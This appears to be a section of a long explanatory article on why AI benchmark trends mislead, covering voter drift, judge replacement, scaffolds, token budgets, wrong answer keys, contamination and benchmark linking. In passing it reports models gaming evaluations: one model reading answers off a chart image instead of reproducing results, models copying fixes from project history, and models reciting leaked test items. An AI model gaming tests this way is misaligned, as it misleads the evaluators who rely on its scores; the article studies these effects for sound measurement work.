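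A voter can pick the better of two answers just by comparing them with each other, but rejecting both requires some standard of what is acceptable. If voters' standards rose, "both are bad" votes should therefore increase without any change in which model wins. The votes from 2024, which make up 92% of the total, fit this pattern. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points from January to August, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The 2023 data are less clear because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models.

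The drift can still affect ratings built from these votes. In their ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64% of all votes pick a winner, its lead is about 75 Elo points. If only 50% do, the lead shrinks to 58, although nobody's preference has changed.

The rise also appears within individual voters, so the arrival of fussier people doesn't fully explain it. Among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. It was 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. Voters who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had become used to better AI elsewhere.

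Chen and colleagues also checked whether people had started asking harder questions. Controlling for the prompt's language, content and difficulty only reduced the trend to 1.63 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Changes to the website did not explain the trend either.

To try to remove the drift, they estimated the monthly shift for each of 18 frequently judged models from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

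Spencer Jones had similarly used the Sun and Mercury to calculate how far a clock error should displace the Moon. In both cases the correction came from other bodies or models, so it was not guaranteed to fit. But his test was more specific, because only a clock error would be likely to displace each body in proportion to its speed. Pickier voters would affect all the models on Arena, but so would prompts that gradually became harder. The correction removes any shared drift without identifying its cause, so the case for pickier voters depends on the other checks.

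Across all votes on the site, including those on new models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models had improved enormously, but rising standards cancelled out the improvement, so anyone who used this share to measure progress would have found none.

The study's data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether people's standards are still rising. The records omit the text of the prompts and identify voters by network address, which several people may share. An AI model assigned the difficulty labels. The models on Arena also improved almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

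### Replacing an AI judge

An AI judge with fixed weights does not become stricter as the answers it grades improve. But when a tester replaces it with a newer model, the grading standard can change suddenly.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured such changes by having successive versions of AI models grade the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

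| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction of the change was unpredictable, even within one model family. Successive Sonnet versions became more lenient and then much harsher. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its scores fall by 133 points with no change in its students' writing.

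Calibrating each judge against 100 essays that people had already graded removed this false decline on average, and usually brought it within 13 points of zero in any one trial. Having both judges grade the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest took about 100. Calibration helped much less with individual essays, where the judges' typical error against the human grades fell from 191 points to 160.

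A new judge can change the spread of scores as well as their average. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave a fixed set of machine learning research proposals to old and new versions of three judges with public weights. The main change from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 was that scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but it gave weak proposals lower scores and strong proposals higher ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote specific comments on each.

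Of the three changes of judge, the one from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 moved the average score least, but on a benchmark a change like that could widen the gap between strong and weak models and so steepen the trend. Adding or subtracting a constant can't correct this, so the tester has to grade the old answers again with the new judge. A judge like Mistral Small 3.2 should not grade these proposals at all. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial gradings are enough to tell which of these problems a new judge has, though a small trial can still get the size of the problem wrong. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on their 48 trial proposals and by 0.73 on the larger set.

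Regrading old answers has a big advantage over re-testing old models because it works even when the models are no longer available. A benchmark owner who keeps every answer can recalculate the whole series with one judge.

The newest judge is not always the best choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with human ones and found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next. The latest release tested, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

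Improving the judge can make new scores incomparable with old ones. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a coding benchmark, replaced its single AI judge with a panel of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The panel was more consistent when it graded the same code again, but it lowered scores by about 4% on average. A chart that joined the old and new scores would therefore understate how much models had improved.

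Some testers check the AI judge continuously by mixing in answers that people have already graded. If the judge starts to disagree with those grades, it has probably changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical version of this check and notes that the check assumes the human grades are still a valid reference. The Arena votes suggest that this assumption can fail within a year. Grades from 2023 would hold a judge to 2023 standards, which is useful for measuring a trend but less useful for finding out whether an answer would satisfy people today.

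### Different words, software and servers

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested how much a score depends on the wording of the questions. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had an AI model reword each problem about 20 times without changing the answer. They gave all the versions to eight open models. One of these, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of the original problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. It solved every version of only 38.2% of the problems, but at least one version of 99.2%.

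These two figures are extremes, and a single rewording of the test would be unlikely to produce either. Among single rewordings, adding blank space made models lose 11.7% of their correct answers, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made them lose 48.9%.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lost far more correct answers than they gained. This imbalance is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93% has only 7% of the problems left to gain. A fairer comparison is the share of correct answers that stayed correct under every rewording. On GSM8K this was 41% for Phi-4 but only 6% for the much weaker Mistral-7B, so by this measure the stronger model was less fragile.

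AI models also checked the rewordings and graded the answers, and no human checked either step. The tested models were small, with at most 34 billion parameters. A newer reasoning model's scores may vary less, at least when only the instructions around the question change. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found differences between prompts that were no larger than chance could explain.

The software that runs a test can matter more than the prompt. In 2023 the company Hugging Face listed Meta's LLaMA-65B on its public leaderboard with a score of about 49% on MMLU, while Meta had reported about 63%. The original test program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, while the leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the full answers. With the original program, LLaMA-65B scored about 64% and Falcon-40B about 56%. With the leaderboard's program, Falcon-40B scored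 higher, at about 53% compared with about 49% for LLaMA-65B.

Such large discrepancies now seem rare on simple tests. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on leading models released between 2023 and 2025, most of the developers' reported scores were close to its own.

The company that hosts an open model can affect its score. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosts and found that some hosts cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. With one host, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so GPT-OSS performed the same at all three levels. Hosts had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3. A new model may therefore score lower in its first weeks than it would a few months later with the same weights. Since the newest models are at the end of the chart, where people look for a change in the trend, this could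 make progress seem to slow down.

The computing resources available to a model can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, they let the model use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points.

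### Scaffolds and tools

Coding leaderboards show how much the scaffold can change a model's score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared SWE-bench leaderboard entries that used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds, and its score ranged from 34% to 63%. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 15.6 points.

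Some of this variation does not come from the choice of scaffold. When the same scaffold and model were entered again later, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. In the largest case, three entries with the same scaffold name and model scored 40%, 55% and 63%. The developers had probably changed the scaffold between entries, so a shared scaffold name does not guarantee that entries were tested under the same conditions.

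Leaderboard entries also differ in ways that nobody recorded, so controlled tests are more informative. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied across scaffolds by 28 points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 when they were included. GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. Opus gained more on these questions than the weaker Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

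The simplest of the three scaffolds gave models a web browser, while the other two gave them a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points may therefore come partly from the tools and partly from how the scaffold organised the work.

A scaffold can help one model and hurt another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on CORE-Bench, where they have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. These are the scores on the revised, 39-task version of CORE-Bench.

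| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 92% | 95% |
| OpenCode | 82% | 85% |
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51% |

Reasoning settings were not identical in every cell, and one task is worth 2.6 points, so the small differences mean little. The CORE-Agent result is much too large to dismiss in this way. In that scaffold, GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs, sometimes after giving up on the code, compared with 1% in Codex. Progress measured with CORE-Agent would have depended heavily on which company released the latest model.

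Such reversals are more common on some benchmarks than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, with estimates from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench. The 0.15 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Scaffolds can agree on a ranking overall and still disagree about two leading models, so the 0.85 estimate is consistent with the table.

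Small tests can also exaggerate a scaffold's importance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%. But retesting Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed raised its score from 73% to 87%, so a difference of two tasks out of 15 can easily be luck.

### More attempts and larger budgets

Allowing more attempts per task can shrink the measured gain between two models while raising both models' scores. Suppose an old model has a 30% chance of solving each task and a new one has a 60% chance. On a single attempt, the new model leads by 30 points. With five independent attempts, the old model solves 83% of the tasks at least once and the new one solves 99%, so the lead falls to 16 points. If the old model were given one attempt and the new one five, the measured gain would be 69 points.

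Budgets usually limit tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising even at ten times the budget that public tests typically report.

In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling added 4 points, gaining 20 points would take 32 times as many tokens, and gaining 40 would take about 1,000 times as many.

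AISI varied the token budget and the model separately in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, but budget can't explain the nearly sixfold improvement between the two models, because both had the same one.

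In another set of cybersecurity tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens. This fixed budget makes the models comparable, but it understates what they can do. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. Recent models also benefit more from large budgets than older ones do, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it would with a larger budget. As in the invented example of the time limit, both trends are correct, but they measure progress under different conditions.

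### Whether a gain from a better scaffold or larger budget is real

Suppose a company releases a model that scores 20 points higher than its previous one, but half of the increase comes from a better scaffold and a larger budget. Whether all 20 points count as progress depends on what you want to know.

A researcher studying how fast models improve has to keep the scaffold and budget fixed so that changes in score reflect only changes in the models. Doing so matters most for forecasts. A better scaffold can raise scores once, but the next model will not get the same boost unless scaffolds keep improving. If growing budgets drove part of a trend, extending it assumes that spending will keep multiplying. Studying whether AI is speeding up AI research also requires removing these effects, because otherwise a tester's decision to spend more could look like a breakthrough in training.

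The other answer is that all 20 points are real. This is the right answer for someone buying a coding assistant, and even more so for someone defending a computer network, because attackers can use any scaffold and budget they can afford. AISI points out that spending more tokens takes no special technical skill.

People who hold this view can also argue that using a good scaffold or a large budget well is part of a model's capability. If a new model can work productively for 100 million tokens and its predecessor gets stuck after 1 million, a test that stops at 1 million misses an important improvement. This is a strong argument against relying on a small fixed budget, but it does not justify comparing an old model on a small budget with a new one on a large budget. Testing both models at both budgets would show how much better the new one uses the extra tokens.

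The same applies to scaffolds. If an old model also gains 10 points in the new scaffold, its original score understated what it could do, and those 10 points are not an improvement in the model. If only the new model gains, the improvement depends on both the new model and the scaffold.

| Question | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| How much have models improved? | Old and new models in the same scaffolds, at several equal budgets |
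| What can AI do now? | The best available model, scaffold and budget |
| What does a customer get for a given price? | Complete products at equal cost per task |
| Has the same work become cheaper? | The cost of reaching a fixed score at each date |

The last comparison can reveal progress that scores miss. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex, the older model, cost about 60% less. Someone who always used the latest release would have paid more for the same result.

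## Flawed questions, leaked questions and newly written tests

Testers can give every model the same judge, scaffold and budget and still get a misleading trend, because some questions have wrong answers in the key and others have ended up in training data, where newer models may have seen them.

### Wrong keys and unfair tests

Audits usually start with the questions that strong models keep failing. Reviewers then work out whether the mistake is in the model's answer, the grading or the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rope-tension problem on which GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and got no credit, because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

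OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that the model did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The tests often accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

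OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. The problems that o3 always passed may also have faults, such as tests that accept wrong solutions.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, so progress would soon have seemed to stall however much models improved. But the top score in Vals AI's ranking had reached 97% by September 2026. A score of 97% on 500 problems allows at most 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either many of these problems were difficult rather than impossible, or the model somehow had information about what the hidden tests required.

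OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers had found 249. Some of the tasks' tests were too strict and others too lenient, so the faults could lower or raise scores.

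Datacurve, which makes a competing test called DeepSWE, estimated how often each kind of grading error happens. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on them and had an AI judge check the solutions. The official tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. With those error rates, a true improvement from 40% to 90% would appear as a rise from about 36% to 69%. But a perfect model would score only 76%, and the leading models had already passed that, so the rates can't hold for every model on the full benchmark. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history, which may be one reason.

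Hard knowledge tests have similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam using subject experts and AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards the score. On the revised test, the seven models in their results table scored 8 to 11.5 points higher, and their ranking stayed the same.

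The gaps between the models changed, however. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrank from 9 points to 8, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 shrank from 15.5 to 11.8. DeepSeek gained the most because it had done especially badly on questions with a faulty statement or answer. Before the corrections, it scored 8% on those questions and Opus 4.6 scored 20%. Afterwards, both got about half right. Opus 4.6 may have been better at guessing what a badly worded question meant, or it may have seen some of the faulty answers in training.

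An audit can also overcorrect a score. Ansari and colleagues audited the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. They reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and the test shrank from 202 questions to 116. The original score was equivalent to about 95 correct answers, which is 82% of 116, so removing failed questions is enough to explain the whole rise. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the auditors did not look for them among the questions the model had got right.

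Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing. They kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of them, and used the same grading procedure before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.5% to 78%. The faults had made both models look much less able than they were, but had hardly changed the gap between them.

Statistics can help reviewers decide which questions to check. If weak models agree with the answer key on a question more often than strong ones do, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates the ability of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had wrong or subjective answers, compared with 3% of the others.

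### How five wrong keys can change a gap

Wrong answer keys matter most when models are nearly perfect, because few other mistakes are left. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five of which have wrong keys. On the other 95, an old model gets 85 right and a new one gets 90. The new model answers all five faulty questions correctly and gets no credit for them. The old model answers one of them correctly and happens to match the wrong key on two others. The test therefore scores the models 87 and 90, when correct keys would have given them 86 and 95.

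| | Old model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the faulty key | 87 | 90 | 3 |
| Score with the corrected key | 86 | 95 | 9 |

Correcting 5% of the answer keys triples the gap between the old and new models. With the faulty key, the new model appears to make about a quarter fewer mistakes than the old one, but it actually makes almost two-thirds fewer.

Correcting the answer key can also shrink a model's lead. If the new model had learned the five wrong answers from a leaked copy of the test, it would score 95 with the faulty key and 90 with the corrected one. Its lead would fall from 8 points to 4.

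A model that agrees with many of a benchmark's wrong labels may have seen them in training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one reward model (a model that scores answers during training) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. A leak would explain the difference, but so would training aimed too closely at the benchmark.

### Leaks and deliberate targeting

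Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. It can happen by accident, because benchmarks and discussions of them are all over the web. Deliberate targeting occurs when a developer trains a model for a particular benchmark without using its actual items, for example by generating similar questions or having the model practise its answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) draws the same distinction, calling the first "benchleaking" and the second "benchmaxxing".

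A model that remembers an answer doesn't have to work it out, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a new question. Training aimed at a test usually teaches some real skill, but the skill may be narrow. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared two sets of training data for recognising when two texts state the same problem, one of which followed the recipe used to build the test. The model trained on that set led the other by 45 points on the test's easy questions, but by less than 10 on real cases in which people had printed the same problem in two languages. On the real cases, both models did worse than the model they had started from.

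The best evidence of contamination is a model reproducing test material from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per problem for each model. All three could reproduce details of the original fix for some problems, and in the strongest cases the fix itself. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which software version introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. These results show that the models had seen some of the fixes, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

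*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tried to measure this leakage. The study tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

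The study then marked every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The penalty is probably too harsh for ERNIE, since it would surely have solved some of those problems without having memorized them. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 4%, which can't reflect its real programming ability. But the method also misses any leaked item that a model learned from but didn't recite word for word.

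Contamination distorts a trend if newer models have seen more of the test than older ones. The same study found signs of this in two versions of the Kimi model. While working, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned possible hidden grading rules in nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, such rules appeared in 34 of 66 tasks for the newer version and 6 of 66 for the older one. An AI judge did the counting, and some of the rules could be good guesses, such as the vocal ranges of a four-part choir, which are fairly standard.

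Developers try to keep tests out of their training data, but simple filters miss a lot. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how one developer searched its data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in a benchmark, then deleted the documents that matched closely enough. This method can't find reworded or translated questions.

The effect of a leak also varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares a model trained with and without the overlapping documents. Removing them noticeably lowered some scores but not others. On a set of hard programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way. The removal also took out legitimate practice questions, so the drops are not purely the effect of losing leaked answers. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that the boost from a leak can fade as training continues and return when the model is fine-tuned on similar tasks. An assistant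 can therefore have an inflated score even if its base model seemed clean.

### New items by the old recipe

Testers can measure how much a leak raised scores by writing new questions the same way as the old ones, keeping them away from developers and comparing models' scores on the two sets.

In the classic example from image recognition, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet, a test that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photos from the same website and period as the originals and gave workers similar instructions for choosing them. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the originals. The best model scored 83% on the original test and 72% on the new one.

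The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. In a straight-line fit to the results, each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new ones. If years of tuning to the old images had produced false progress, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones. Instead, from AlexNet, an early neural network in the study, to the best model, accuracy rose by 26 points on the old images and 28 on the new ones. Each model's score on the old images was a misleading guide to its accuracy on new images, but the trend across models was about right. Recht and colleagues note that they could not rule out an equal amount of overfitting in every model.

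In 2024, GSM1k applied the idea to language models, using new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. According to *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), some model families' scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while others barely changed. Such unequal drops can change the order of models that had similar scores on the old test. They can also distort a trend in a way that the nearly parallel drops on ImageNet did not.

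Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models ranked on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect a serious leak, since a model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places.

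This is more reassuring about rankings than about progress. If each year's models have been trained on more of a test's questions than the previous year's, the newest can rank first correctly but by too large a margin. The study also used fairly old models, from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Rewording questions can also miss most of a leak's effect. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on 100 leaked questions. Scores on those questions rose by 25 points compared with similar questions that had not leaked, but scores on reworded versions the models had never seen also rose by 19 points. Comparing the original and reworded questions would therefore reveal only 6 of the 25 points. A model that has learned to solve a particular problem can still solve it when the wording changes, so a convincing check needs new problems.

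### Questions newer than the model

Another way to avoid leaks is to use questions written after the developer collected the training data. Recent studies that compare a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff have produced mixed results.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known before the models' training cutoff. A model can learn an outcome from its training data even if it has never seen the question. With such questions removed, cloud-based models' lead over locally run ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. Because the study had also added some newer questions, it repeated the comparison using only the recent ones from its original set, to check that the additions had not caused the change.

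*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that all three models it checked scored higher on older problems. The largest difference, about one point, was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the results varied by contest, and in some contests scores on older problems were similar or lower. Contest problems also differ in difficulty from year to year, so the dates alone can't show that a leak caused the higher scores.

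Two other studies found no such pattern. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover published research findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after GPT-5's cutoff. GPT-5 did slightly better on the older medium tasks and the newer hard tasks, but the margins of error were large. These studies don't rule out contamination on other tests. A paper's findings may be in the training data without being in a form that helps a model repeat the research.

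### Whether the new questions are harder

A drop on new questions may simply mean that they are harder, even if their writers tried to match the old ones.

One way to check is to see how people respond. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers agreed that each image showed the object in its label. They then built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photos, each with a different level of agreement.

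| Average share of workers who chose the image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions had correct labels, and the models had seen none of the images before. The choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points, so Recht and colleagues concluded that slightly harder images probably caused most of the original drop. Matching the old test was difficult even with people's help. Workers had chosen the original images 71% of the time and the first version's images 73% of the time, but models still scored much lower on the new images.

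A second check uses models trained before the old test came out. Neither test's questions can have leaked to these models, so if they also do worse on the new test, it is probably harder. Suppose an early model scores 50% on the old test and 44% on the new one, while a recent model scores 80% and 65%. The early model's 6-point drop is an estimate of the extra difficulty. The other 9 points of the recent model's 15-point drop may come from a leak or from targeting.

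This assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, but on ImageNet, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best model lost 10.7. A careful tester would therefore compare recent models with equally capable early ones, but almost no such early language models exist. In one collection of 12 models that Xiao and Cheng examined, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. In a larger collection, the clean models were few and weak, and two reasonable ways of averaging the results gave opposite answers.

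Xiao and Cheng instead subtracted the drop they saw in a Llama 2 model that had not been deliberately contaminated. This mattered a great deal on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage. Rewording alone lowered that model's score by about 21 points, a drop that could have been mistaken for evidence of a serious leak.

Opoku and Banahene use a third method, which doesn't need an old model. They write questions that have never been public and reword them in the same way as the benchmark's questions. If a model also does worse on the reworded private questions, the rewording itself lowers scores. The size of that effect may still differ between the private questions and the benchmark, so they report how the answer changes under different assumptions. For five open models, they found no clear advantage on the original wording of GSM8K or of a science test. But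 a model can keep most of the benefit of a leaked question when the question is reworded, so this result doesn't show that the models hadn't trained on leaked questions.

### METR's public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are public. METR recalculated the horizons without those 34 tasks, and most changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop equals about two months of progress at the pace METR found for models released since 2024.

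METR traced the fall almost entirely to RE-Bench, a group of five public machine learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The model was also unusually good at other problems that involve optimising a program. METR therefore thinks its success was probably genuine, and that the fall shows how much a few tasks can matter.

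The comparison can't settle the question because METR has no private RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks removes every task of this kind, some of the longest in the suite, so it changes what the test measures as well as how familiar it might be to the models. New private research problems of the same kind and length would be a better check. The results for the other models are good evidence against a large, general advantage on public tasks, at least for 50% horizons, though the 80% horizons of many recent models fell somewhat more.

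Keeping the tasks private also doesn't prevent targeting if developers know the topics. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had published short descriptions of many tasks. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 tasks fell in that range, and many of the published descriptions of tasks about that long involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A company could train on similar problems and raise its model's measured horizon by solving just one or two more tasks. The post does not accuse any company of doing this on purpose, since these skills are valuable anyway. In a reply, one of the original METR study's co-authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into the results. Unlike a leak, this kind of targeting would raise scores on public and private tasks alike, so detecting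 it requires a comparison with other benchmarks.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

When models get close to a perfect score, test makers often make a harder test by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This selection gives those models low starting scores, and part of the later rise would have happened even without real progress.

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 candidate questions. It always answers 600 correctly, never answers 200 correctly, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, for an average score of 70%. If the test maker runs it once and keeps only the questions it fails, about 300 remain, and its score on them is zero. On a second run it would get about 50 of them right, or 17%, because about 100 are questions it gets right half the time. Another model with the same average score but unrelated mistakes would get about 70%. Real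 models share many mistakes, so the jump would be smaller, but some of it would still have nothing to do with progress.

A filter like this also collects questions with wrong answer keys, since a good model fails a question whenever the key is wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels other researchers had checked. The labels were wrong for 11% of all the images, 28% of those that one common model got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 models in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of hard question a test maker wants.

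Humanity's Last Exam went through a filter of this kind, which may be one reason Zhai and colleagues found so many faults in it. On a test like this, the filter makes the first scores too low, and wrong answer keys keep later scores from reaching 100%. The curve then rises too steeply at first and levels off too early.

Test makers can avoid much of this by having people check the questions. ImageNet-A started with images that one model had misclassified, but people then picked out the clear ones, and Guo found wrong labels in about 10% of its images, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Checking doesn't remove the disadvantage of the models used as filters, since the questions were chosen because those models got them wrong. A chart of progress should leave those models out or show their scores on a random sample of questions taken before the filtering.

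## Joining many tests into one long series

According to Epoch AI, AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A single very hard test would not solve the problem, because it could not separate the older models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on it, although the second was much more capable.

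A long trend therefore has to combine several tests. This requires linking, which means putting the tests' results on one scale using models or questions they have in common.

### Lining up two tests

Suppose a new test replaces an old one, and three models have taken both.

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 41 | 19 |
| Q | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| R | 80 | 60 | 20 |

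Scores on the new test are 20 points lower on average, so we add 20 to every score on it. A later model that scores 75 on the new test gets 95 on the old scale, and one that scores 90 gets 110. Linked scores can exceed 100 because they are no longer percentages.

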